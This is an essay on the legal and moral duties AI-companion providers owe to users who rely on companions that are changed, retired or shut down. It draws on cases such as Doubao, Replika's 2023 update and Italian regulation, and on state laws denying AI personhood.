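# Protecting People Who Rely on AI Companions Without Granting the AI Moral Status

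## What users of AI companions rely on and how they lose it

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for continuing friendship, romance or emotional support. For about two years, Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming in south-west China, had a companion in ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao that she had based on Scaramouche, a character in the video game *Genshin Impact*. In July 2026 ByteDance closed the feature that supported such characters, and nothing Li built on other platforms came close to replacing it, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*.

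The companies behind AI companions can change, retire or close them more or less at will. Could contract law, consumer law or rules modelled on family law protect users without assuming that anyone owes the AI anything? Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have moral status, that is, matter for its own sake so that someone could wrong it, but we don't need to settle that to see that a company's decision upset Li. A law that keeps companions running may also keep people in bonds that harm them, and that worry deserves equal weight.

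### Who uses AI this way

Li's companion ran inside a general-purpose app, so a definition based only on how companies market their products would exclude her. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, and take no position on whether the system itself benefits. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) think that public debate and policy wrongly start from the picture of a lonely person who deliberately seeks comfort from a dedicated companion chatbot. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over OpenAI's model GPT-4o, notes that earlier research on loss also dealt mainly with companion apps and social robots.

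For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 American adult internet users in May 2026. Of these, 27% had used a language model such as ChatGPT or Gemini for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes in the previous six months. The share was 36% among those under 30, 38% among those aged 30 to 49, and 14% among those 65 and over. Of these companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, a leading app for chatting with invented characters. The last two figures count use for any purpose, but they suggest that a law covering only products sold as companions would miss most companion users.

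The 27% figure is broad because one of the seven purposes was simple entertainment. Rainie and Husser (2026), who published the full tables under the same title, report that 66% of the companion users had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. As shares of all adult internet users, about 5% have turned to a chatbot when lonely and between 2% and 3% have used one for romantic chat. When asked to describe the relationship, 45% of companion users chose "just a tool" and 17% chose something like a friend or confidant.

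A larger group, 38%, agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI (16% strongly, 22% somewhat). That is about one in ten adult internet users. But the question was about AI in general, and someone who would miss chatbots may not care much which one they use.

This survey does not cover teenagers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. Counts by platform are harder to use. De Freitas reports 28 million active users for Character.AI, while the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, citing Reuters, reports about 12 million a month in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026). The two figures may measure different things.

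### What a persona consists of

The persona is the stable character that a user meets, and no single file contains it. 爱范儿 describes several layers that work together, and an update can alter any of them without the user's knowledge. To see what each layer contributes, suppose a user who writes to her companion most evenings tells it tonight that her sister has rung again and she feels useless.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it composes replies. If a platform changes the weights but keeps the companion's name, the replies may become shorter, flatter or oddly repetitive. When Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, users complained that their characters talked less, repeated themselves and no longer fitted their earlier personalities. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its study of 30 occasions on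 which platforms changed or ended people's companions.

System instructions are text that the operator places before every conversation to tell the model who it is and how to behave. One line can change a companion's manner. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) quotes Anthropic's instructions for its model Claude Opus 4, which told it never to open a reply by calling a question or idea good or fascinating. If an operator adds such a line to a companion that used to begin with warm praise, the user with the difficult sister gets advice straight away, even though the model hasn't changed.

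Safety filters check messages and replies, then block, soften or redirect them. A message such as "I feel useless" might trigger one. OpenAI began routing some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, especially those about emotional distress, to separate reasoning models. Some users, whose companion had changed while they were upset, objected that the switch interrupted established conversations and moved them off the model they preferred.

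Stored memory is the information a system selects from old conversations and feeds into the current one. Without it, a user who mentions their sister has to explain again who she is. Users also rely on the chat history they can see on the screen. When the companion app Chai experimentally cut the visible history to the latest 14 days, users protested that they went back to older conversations to continue them.

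Finally, users rely on the interface, which includes the app, the voice and the picture. A new voice reading the same words may sound like a stranger. Losing an app may be only a nuisance. When SpicyChat's iPhone app disappeared from Apple's store and later stopped working, its users could still reach the same companions on the web. Do and colleagues treat this as the mildest kind of disruption they recorded.

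A transcript does not preserve a persona because, as 爱范儿 points out, it shows what a character once said but cannot supply what the character would say next. ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their characters to its sister app Maoxiang, but the two apps do not share servers. One user, Tang, gave up after finding advertisements in Maoxiang and characters that slipped easily out of role. A legal right to a copy of their data would therefore give users a record and perhaps some material for rebuilding the character. Continuity, in the sense of a companion that stays available and recognisably the same, would require someone to keep the whole system running. Even then, it would be hard to say how much change makes a different character, since providers adjust the system's layers all the time and few adjustments go that far.

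### Four kinds of loss

After a *persona change*, the companion still answers and keeps its name, and perhaps its memories, but users find that it behaves like someone else. The best-known case is Replika, a companion app whose maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023.

In a *model retirement*, the provider withdraws one model but keeps the service running. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where some users had thought of it as a friend. To users, a retirement feels much like a persona change. De Freitas told Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, that users of both apps felt their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

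A *shutdown* ends a whole companion service or feature. Soulmate, another companion app, closed entirely. Doubao closed only its characters and kept the rest of the app, which had 382 million monthly users that June. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company's notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), warns that the platform will wind down if no suitable bid arrives.

In *exclusion*, a provider cuts off one group of users while everyone else keeps access. Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and then, in late 2025, ended open-ended chat for them. It was under legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The provider says it is acting to protect the users it excludes, and because the service still runs, it could in principle let them back in.

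The study by Do and colleagues gives some idea of how common each kind of loss is, though it sorts events by what the platform changed. Of the 30 events, which ran from February 2023 to May 2026, eight ended a whole service and three removed a single model or character. In most of the rest, the companion stayed but the platform rationed it (seven events), narrowed what it could talk about (five) or replaced the underlying model (four). The sample leans towards painful cases because, apart from outright removals, it includes only events to which users visibly objected. The reasons for the changes may matter more for the law. Safety or regulation played a part in 15 events, and commercial or organisational trouble in 11. A rule that made companions harder to change would often conflict with another rule, or a lawsuit, that demanded the change.

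The researchers also compared posts in the platforms' Reddit forums before and after 19 of the events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking rose immediately. Several of these increases were larger where the platform had cut off users' means of keeping up the relationship. These are changes in what communities write, so we cannot infer from them how many individuals were harmed.

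Users understand the same event differently. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of five Reddit communities, found that people tend to separate the companion from the infrastructure that runs it, and that their experience depends partly on whether they think the loss is final. Li, for example, told the chatbot on the last day that this was not the end and that she would find it again. Her hope is easy to sympathise with, but someone who believes this can spend months searching. Knox and colleagues include among a companion's potentially harmful traits its exposure to "product sunsetting", the trade's term for withdrawing a product, and its lack of any natural ending.

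### Attachment and emotional dependence

Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. According to the theory, stress or discomfort triggers an innate drive to seek out someone who seems reliable and protective. De Freitas names four markers of an attachment relationship and argues that users of AI companions show all of them.

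Seeking closeness is the easiest marker to find. In interviews, 14 Replika users described daily sessions that lasted from minutes to hours, and some kept the app open while they worked. In a separate survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. Separation distress, the second marker, covers grief and longing for the lost figure, and it can grow with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which participants' sadness at the end of their weekly conversations increased over time, and increased faster when researchers had made the AI more relationship-seeking.

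A safe haven is a source of comfort in distress. Experiments have found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness temporarily, about as well as talking to a human stranger, although in another study daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better. A secure base gives someone the confidence to explore, pursue goals and manage alone. The evidence that companions provide this is thin. De Freitas concedes that it is the most tentative of the four claims, and cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university.

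*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) uses a stricter definition of attachment, drawn from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who distinguished it from a wider class of affectional bonds. An affectional bond lasts, concerns one particular figure, matters emotionally, and brings a wish for contact and distress at involuntary separation. It becomes attachment only if the person also finds security in the figure, both as a haven and as a base. Long hours of use don't show that a person finds either. By this test, much of the evidence about AI companions shows at most an affectional bond. I would not want a legal argument to depend on the stricter definition, and it doesn't have to, because affectional bonds already include distress at involuntary separation. For legal purposes, attachment can mean a bond in which a person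 seeks closeness and comfort from the companion and is distressed by its loss.

Emotional dependence differs from attachment in that it damages a person's functioning, choices or human relationships. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. Two users in Sixth Tone's report illustrate the difference. Li chatted for more than five hours a day at first, but she credits the character with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Chen based a chatbot on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. It made her cling to the past, and she came to value it above her real memories of their relationship. Both women grieved and looked for substitutes when Doubao closed the feature. The strength of a user's grief is therefore poor evidence of whether the bond was doing good or harm.

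Providers can also make a bond worse. De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates make a companion an unreliable source of support, which leads to anxious, reassurance-seeking attachment. If that is right, some stability would reduce dependence, at least for people already attached. Depending on AI for answers is a separate problem. In a poll by Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, 39% of American language-model users said they were growing too dependent on the models instead of thinking for themselves, but people can also depend on a search tool this way without feeling any attachment to it.

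### Financial, practical and emotional reliance

Reliance means arranging one's life, money or feelings in the expectation that the companion will continue. Users can do this without being emotionally dependent on the companion, and the kind of reliance affects what a remedy could fix.

Financial reliance is the simplest to measure. People pay for subscriptions and extra features, and may keep paying while the future of the service is in doubt. 爱范儿 reports that Character.AI subscriptions still renew during the company's bankruptcy sale. Chen paid for a second version of her former boyfriend on another platform after the first one was gone. A refund can cover unused months, but not the money a user spends trying to rebuild what she had.

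Practical reliance means depending on a companion for help with tasks. Tang, the user who gave up on Maoxiang, had worked out the dialogue and plot of her stories with Doubao's characters, and she lost that way of working. Many people who use AI for company also consult it on serious matters. Rainie and Husser report that 67% of companion users had consulted it about health or lifestyle, 41% about finances and 30% about legal matters. Notice and a usable export would help most with this kind of reliance, because another system can often take over the task.

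Emotional reliance means expecting comfort, company or understanding from a companion. Wang, a student in Hebei province with few friends at school, had treated her Doubao character as a late-night psychologist. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% of companion users had told AI things that they would not tell other people, and one respondent, isolated by ill health, relied on it to meet social needs. A competing product with the same functions may not meet such a person's needs, just as Li's attempts to recreate Scaramouche failed. Money is poorly suited to remedying this loss, and restoring the companion may be a bad remedy if the user is in Chen's position.

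## Duties to the user that do not depend on the AI's moral status

When ByteDance closed Doubao's character feature, it may have wronged Li without wronging Scaramouche. We have strict duties regarding many things that lack moral status, because of what they mean to a person who has it. Philosophers distinguish this kind of duty *regarding* something from a duty *to* someone.

### The heirloom, the grave and the pet

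If a jeweller carelessly loses a watch that belonged to a customer's grandmother, the jeweller has broken a duty regarding the watch, but that duty was owed to the customer. A new watch at the same price would not make up for the loss, even though the old watch itself was not wronged. A useful test of whom a duty is owed to is who could cancel it. In this case the customer could have, by telling the jeweller to throw the watch away.

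A company can wrong people by what it does to something they do not own. A cemetery company may own the ground, and the remains have no price, but the company wrongs the family if it digs up a grave without telling them. Users of AI companions are in a similar position, since they own neither the model nor the app. The grave is a less clear example than the watch, because digging it up may also wrong the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle of this kind about deathbed promises, which seem binding although nobody is left to disappoint.

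Attachment to a pet is the closest comparison to attachment to an AI companion, but also the most misleading, because animals can suffer and so plausibly have moral status. A kennel that loses a dog wrongs the owner, but one that starves it also wrongs the dog, even with the owner's permission. The law partly reflects this. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Idaho and Utah both require people to feed and care for animals and forbid torturing them, and argues that these duties exist for the animals' own sake. Reasoning from pets to AI companions therefore risks assuming, without noticing, that the AI can be wronged too. The comparison needs only the owner's grievance, which can exist even when the dog is no worse off, as when a kennel gives the dog to a kind stranger with whom it thrives.

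### The argument from reliance and vulnerability

The case for protecting users can be set out in five steps:

1. The company invites people to rely on the companion's continuing.
2. It can foresee that many will do so, and that losing the companion, or finding it changed, will hurt them.
3. Users are vulnerable to the company's choice, because the company alone decides whether the companion continues and users can do little to protect themselves.
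4. Anyone who invites reliance from people vulnerable in this way must take reasonable care over how they end it.
5. So the company owes its users care in how it changes or ends the service.

None of these steps concerns what the AI is or feels. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median answer put the likelihood of AI having inner experiences of some kind in the next ten years at between 25% and 30%. The argument here would hold just as well if the right figure were zero or 100 percent.

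The first premise is easy to establish for an app sold as a friend or lover. It is harder to establish for a general-purpose chatbot, which is what most companion users have used. A provider can invite reliance through design as well as advertising, for instance by giving the chatbot a memory and letting users build lasting characters. But a company that built a tool some users later fell in love with has invited less reliance than Replika's maker did. On this argument, it owes those users less, at least until it learns of their attachment and continues to profit from it.

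Companies can hardly dispute the second premise now. Knox and colleagues recall that when Electronic Arts closed its ageing game *Pet Society* in 2013, people who still looked after virtual pets there protested online. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that a preliminary search of only five Reddit communities found more than 80,000 posts about endings with AI companions. We can infer little from that number about how many people suffered or how badly, but providers in 2026 have had warning that these endings can distress users.

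*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) helps explain the third premise. It describes the interaction as having three parties, the user, the companion and the company, although the user experiences only two. A human friend who changes has at least taken part in the friendship, whereas the company is outside the relationship and can revise it by altering the model, the instructions or the memory without asking.

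The fourth premise is the moral principle that the argument needs, and two philosophers give different reasons for accepting it.

### Scanlon on expectations and Goodin on vulnerability

Some philosophers think that breaking a promise is wrong because it violates a useful or fair social practice. Others, including Scanlon (1998) in *Promising*, think it directly wrongs the person whose expectations the promise-breaker disappoints. Scanlon's Principle F applies when one party voluntarily and intentionally leads another to expect them to do something, knows that the other wants to be sure of it, and acts in order to give that assurance, and both parties openly understand all of this. The first party must then do it unless the other releases them or there is some special justification.

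Few companion companies have met these conditions, because a company that reserves the right to change its service has usually not assured anyone that it won't. But Scanlon also has principles for expectations that fall short of a promise. His principle of due care forbids carelessly leading people into reasonable but false expectations when they stand to lose significantly by relying on them. His principle of loss prevention requires anyone who has intentionally or negligently created such an expectation to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that Principle F requires people to do what they said they would, whereas the other principles allow them to warn the other party of the mistake or compensate them for the loss instead.

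The conclusion therefore concerns how a company ends a service. The argument gives Li a claim to honest notice and perhaps to help or money, but not to lifelong access to Scaramouche. Contract law has a related concept, the reliance interest. Warning users also seems to help. Do and colleagues cite research in which telling users in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end reduced their feelings of loss compared with ending it suddenly, particularly among the more strongly attached.

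An old objection to Scanlon's account of promises is that it is circular: I ought to mow your lawn because you expect me to, and you expect me to because I ought to. *Scanlon on Promising* argues that every attempt to explain promise-breaking as merely disappointing an expectation fails in some such way. The objection matters less for AI companions, because a user who has talked to the same character every night for two years, and has paid for it, has reasons to expect it to be there tomorrow that don't depend on any prior obligation. If the critics are right, breaking a promise is a special wrong that most providers haven't committed, but they may still have misled people or carelessly caused them loss.

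In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that special responsibilities, including those to family, friends and clients, come from other people's vulnerability to what we do, so they extend well beyond the people we have made commitments to. On his account, we owe people more the more they depend on our choices, and a person is always vulnerable to a particular agent with respect to a particular harm. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on Goodin, illustrates this with a passenger who stops breathing on a flight. People trained in resuscitation have a stronger duty to help than a philosopher who doesn't know how. Similarly, when an AI companion is about to be shut down, friends can comfort the user, but only the company can delay the closure or release the data.

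Goodin's principle alone may imply duties in too many cases. A café that closes also hurts its regulars, and an author who ends a series disappoints readers who had organised part of their lives around it. But vulnerability comes in degrees. A café's regulars can usually drink coffee together somewhere else, and readers still have the novels. The argument also requires that people were invited to rely on what they lose. These two conditions limit the argument to fewer cases but make it harder to dismiss in those. A company with a duty based on vulnerability must also consider all of a user's interests. Chen's chatbot of her former boyfriend made her cling to the past, so reasonable care might mean ending it gently and not offering to restore it.

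### A false belief about the AI

A critic might object that the user relies on the AI because she mistakenly believes someone is there who cares about her, and that a company has no duty to maintain an illusion.

Much of the reliance doesn't depend on this belief. In the YouGov survey, far more companion users said they would feel a personal loss without AI than described it as something like a friend. The players of *Pet Society* presumably knew that their pets were pictures. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) notes that seeing human qualities in non-human things is natural and often involuntary, as when people respond to characters in films. The argument depends on users' expectation that the companion will be available tomorrow. That expectation is about the company's conduct, and it can be reasonable.

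Some users believe that their companion loves them. If the company encouraged that belief, it can hardly use the belief as an excuse, since Scanlon's principle of due care addresses false expectations. But Teo and colleagues argue that a language model seems human mainly because it uses language, and that this can happen without deliberate design and beyond the developer's full control. A provider may therefore profit from a belief it didn't set out to create, which makes its responsibility less clear.

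The objection does limit what the company owes. If a user thinks that deletion will kill someone, the company should treat her distress as real, but it needn't act as though someone will die. It also has a reason not to reinforce her mistaken belief. A farewell speech in the companion's own voice might console one user but convince another that a person had just died.

### Accepting the risk

Users also chose these products, and most adults know that apps change and shut down. Why should a company owe anything for a risk its users accepted?

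A user can accept that a companion may one day close without accepting every way it could happen, such as learning of the closure from an error message. Similarly, a patient who consents to an operation accepts that it may fail, but does not accept a careless surgeon. A user's dependence can also develop after consent is given. A man who downloads an app out of curiosity and depends on it a year later agreed to the terms when he had little to lose. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses like his, which nobody can fully specify beforehand because they arise through continued interaction.

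This objection rests on the idea that special duties come only from what people have agreed to. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* rejects that as a general rule, partly because the idea can't explain our responsibilities to animals, which can't consent. But it accepts that many special responsibilities have a voluntary element. That seems right here, because someone who joins a service after its operator has warned that it may close takes on more risk than someone who joined years before the warning.

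Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. Similarly, if companion companies close services without warning often enough, users will stop expecting anything better. If expectations are the *only* source of the duty, the companies with the worst records will then owe the least. Goodin's principle avoids this result because a user can remain dependent on a company she no longer trusts.

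### The slide into personhood

The remaining worry is that if the law treats the bond between a person and an AI companion as worth protecting, people may conclude that the companion itself deserves protection, and then rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting AI almost any rights would start a slippery slope that ends with humans disempowered. They expect pressure for such rights to grow, partly because companies design AI to seem human.

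The paper, however, targets rights that belong to the AI. It distinguishes "natural" personhood, for beings that intrinsically deserve rights, from "juristic" personhood, the practical kind that companies have. A rule requiring 90 days' notice to users gives the AI neither. If the company breaks the rule, a human makes the complaint and can settle or drop it.

Liebman's analysis of animal law suggests how to distinguish protecting users from giving an AI rights. He counts anti-cruelty protections as rights because they impose enforceable duties on people and do so for the animals' own sake. Under what he calls the orthodox theory of legal personhood, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, so animals in Idaho and Utah are already limited legal persons, regardless of what those states' statutes declare. Hoel and Aguirre therefore have reason to worry about laws that protect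 a thing for its own sake. A rule for the benefit of users can impose enforceable duties, but not for the AI's sake, so it meets only the first of Liebman's two conditions.

Careless drafting could still imply that the AI has moral status. Utah allows trusts for the care of pets, and as Liebman explains, the animal then counts as the beneficiary and in a sense owns property. A fund that pays to keep a companion running should therefore name the user as beneficiary. Using words such as "custody" and "guardian" would cause the same confusion. Even with careful drafting, people who see companions mentioned in the law could begin to think of a companion as someone. Nobody has good evidence on how likely that is.

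### Kant's and Darling's indirect duties

Immanuel Kant made an older argument for protecting something without giving it moral status. In his lectures on ethics, he held that we have no duties to animals, only duties to humanity that affect how we treat them. On his view, a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer work does not wrong the dog, but he damages in himself the kindness he owes to other people.

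In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2016), Kate Darling, a researcher on human–robot interaction, suggests that society might protect social robots from abuse much as it protects animals, because cruelty to something lifelike could harden people, especially children, towards living beings. People respond to lifelike robots somewhat as they do to animals. In a workshop she helped run, participants who had played with robot dinosaurs balked when the organisers told them to destroy the toys.

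Kant's and Darling's arguments, like the argument from reliance, are ultimately about protecting people, but they differ in whom they restrict. Kant and Darling would restrict anyone who mistreats the dog or the robot, which could well include its owner, while the argument from reliance restricts the company, not the user. Darling's argument also depends on the uncertain claim that cruelty to robots spreads to other relationships, whereas the argument from reliance needs only the much better supported claim that losing a companion hurts people. A legislator could accept either argument without accepting the other.

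### Coeckelbergh's and Gunkel's relational view

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, doubt that we can cleanly set aside the AI's moral status and discuss only the user, as we have so far. The usual method is to decide which property gives a being moral status, such as the capacity to suffer, and then check whether a given being has it. In *Robot Rights? Towards a Social-Relational Justification of Moral Consideration* (2010), Coeckelbergh objects that philosophers agree neither on the property nor on how to detect it in others. He argues that people grant moral consideration within relationships, according to how another being appears to them. In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel similarly argues that we respond to another being before we settle what it is, if we ever do.

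On this view, Li's two years with Scaramouche are part of what could give Scaramouche moral standing. Anyone who claims to protect the bond without taking a position on the companion's moral status would therefore already be taking one.

The five-step argument still holds if the relational view is right, because none of its premises denies that the AI has status. There might be a further duty to the AI alongside the one to the user. The reply to the personhood objection becomes weaker, though, because legal recognition of the bond would help create the standing that Hoel and Aguirre fear. Gunkel's position is milder than it may sound, since Liebman quotes him as expecting that any rights and duties for AI would differ from those of humans. A serious difficulty for the relational view is that companies design how companions appear. If appearance within a relationship can confer moral standing,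 a company could create standing by making its product more charming, and then cite that standing against a regulator who wanted the product changed.

### When the user wants to delete or rewrite the companion

The difference between duties to the user and duties to the AI is clearest when the user wants the companion gone. Li could have deleted Scaramouche at any time during those two years. She could also have rewritten him as a different character, or kept him and never opened the app again. If the only duties are to her, none of this wrongs anyone, just as the jeweller's customer may throw away her own watch. But if Scaramouche had moral status, deleting him might be something like killing, and rewriting him might be more than a minor wrong.

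Duties to users and duties to the AI can also require different remedies. Keeping an old model running on a private server that no user can reach might satisfy a duty to the AI, but it does nothing for the people who miss it. A refund with three months' notice may go some way towards what the company owes users, but it would not serve an AI's interest in continuing, if it had one. And if a companion is harming its user, a duty to the user can be a reason to end it, even though a duty to the AI would be a reason not to.

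A law meant to protect users should let them delete, alter or abandon a companion without giving a reason, and it should not force anyone to accept a restored one. If someone later shows that AI systems have moral status, this part of the law would need the most revision.

### State laws that deny AI personhood

American legislators have been moving to rule that possibility out. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, with laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. These laws differ in scope. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and legislatures to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, weather, plants or astronomical objects. According to Liebman, North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy lists as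 enacted in April 2026, excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) describes a further proposal, from September 2026, that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

Some sponsors of bills denying AI personhood are concerned about AI companions. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) links that state's bill to deaths associated with companions. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, mentioned people trying to marry theirs. But a definition of "person" does not help someone whose companion is harmful or about to disappear. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, expresses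 doubt that denying AI personhood would stop a child from forming an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

Laws against AI personhood generally don't get in the way of protecting users, because users are already persons and the rights would be theirs. Two of the states with such laws have also passed protections for users. Idaho, the first state to bar AI personhood, enacted a chatbot law in spring 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed a law against presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional in the same month that the state narrowed its definition of "person". LexBlog notes that the mental health law lets private parties sue.

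Ohio's House Bill 469 (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*) would classify AI systems as "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and void any marriage or personal union with one. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in September 2025, and it was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. A rule requiring notice or a refund would easily be compatible with the bill, but a family-law rule would be compatible only if it did not treat the companion as something like a spouse.

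Another clause could hurt users. It would attribute all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The clause is meant to stop AI systems from owning property, but a provider might cite it against a user who claims the character she wrote or the memories built up in two years of conversation. Any right to export or transfer a companion would need an express exception to the clause.

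*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) summarizes the other clause as making users liable for harm that an AI system causes. The bill's text assigns responsibility to "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". A companion company would probably count as an owner, since the definition includes anyone who operates the system, and developers would remain liable for defective design. But a company could argue that a user harmed by her own companion had employed it herself, or that relying on a general-purpose chatbot for love was misuse. Missouri's committee version, published by the Missouri House of Representatives, at least defines an "end-user" separately, as someone who relies on the system without controlling it. Neither Ohio clause clearly covers a shutdown, where the company's decision causes the harm rather than anything the AI produced.

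New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, shows that a legislature can base protections for users on the view that chatbots are not people. It follows a model bill by three advocacy groups that treats chatbots "as products, not people" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots does not injure users, and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. This duty is stricter than the five-step argument supports, but it concerns injury from using a chatbot and may not cover injury from losing one. The bill would also generally limit the retention of chat logs to two years. That is a sensible privacy rule for most users, but a companion that draws on old conversations might start to lose information about its longest-term users.

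## Replika's 2023 change and its measured effects

The best evidence that a company can hurt people by changing their companion comes from Replika. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play for all users without warning. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues examined what users wrote at the time and ran experiments modelled on the change (*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, 2024). Also in February 2023, an Italian regulator, acting mainly to protect children, ordered a halt that cut off every Replika user in Italy, including adults.

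### The Italian order and the worldwide change

Press reports had described tests in which Replika gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Italian data protection authority found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and kept working even when a user said they were underage. On 2 February 2023 the authority signed an emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023), and announced it the next day. The order required Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing the data of users in Italy at once and to report within 20 days on what it had done. Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy.

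Around the time of the order, companions around the world began to refuse sexual conversation, although the order applied only in Italy and did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play even there. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as Luka's response to the order. Tong reports in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied any connection with the ban or with pressure from investors, and said she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards. A company acting under a regulator's order has a better excuse than one acting by choice. Neither account explains the lack of warning, because nothing in the order stopped Luka from telling users in other countries about the change in advance.

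Before the update, subscribers could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companion, and roughly half of all Replika users treated it as a romantic partner. Afterwards, it responded to such messages by blandly asking to change the subject. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose, whom he had "married" in the app. He told Tong that she was now "a shell of her former self". At times she briefly seemed like the old Lily Rose before turning cold again, which he attributed to further changes in the code. A Reddit user quoted by PC Gamer called what remained of their companion "a brain damaged husk Luka keeps alive to lure me back". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Non-paying users, who had never had erotic role-play, also complained of altered personalities, so the update apparently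 changed more than that feature.

Kuyda and Artem Rodichev, formerly Replika's head of AI, disagree about whether Luka had invited this reliance. Kuyda told Tong that the company had never promised adult content and that most of its advertisements presented Replika as a helpful friend, though it had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures. Rodichev said that Luka emphasised sexual role-play once it realised that this sold subscriptions. Their dispute is about sex, but Luka certainly invited romance, because it sold users the option of making the companion a partner or spouse.

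On 24 March Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* quotes Kuyda's message to them that the only way to make up for the loss was to return their partners "exactly the way they were". According to Motherboard, she also told users that for some of them Replika had been the most supportive relationship of their lives, which is hard to reconcile with her remark a week earlier that nobody was meant to get so involved. On 25 March she said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. That figure is poor evidence that few people cared, because only a day had passed and the eligible group presumably included many who had left the app or had never used it for sex.

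The episode did no visible damage to the business. Luka reported 250,000 paying subscribers in March and 500,000 in July (the July figure is from *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, Kahn, 2023). The restoration may have helped, and the totals don't show how many of the people who were hurt stayed. Still, a company whose subscribers double within months of such a change has little commercial reason to avoid another.

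### The fine in Italy

The Italian authority suspended its block in June 2023 on several conditions, including an age check at registration and an updated privacy policy. Luka had by then promised Italian users romantic but not sexual conversation when the service reopened, so the restoration of sexual conversation would not extend to them. Boles wrote in September 2026 that Italy still bans the app, which seems to conflict with the authority's account that it suspended the block.

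In its final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the authority held that at the time of the order Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data, had informed users poorly and had no way to check their age. Some faults remained in 2025, when a child could still register with a false date of birth, correct it afterwards and keep using the app. The authority fined Luka 5 million euros, and an appeal followed.

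Jurisdiction may matter on appeal. Luka argued that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge, but the Italian authority saw no evidence of one. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the same authority's order against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged infringements, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

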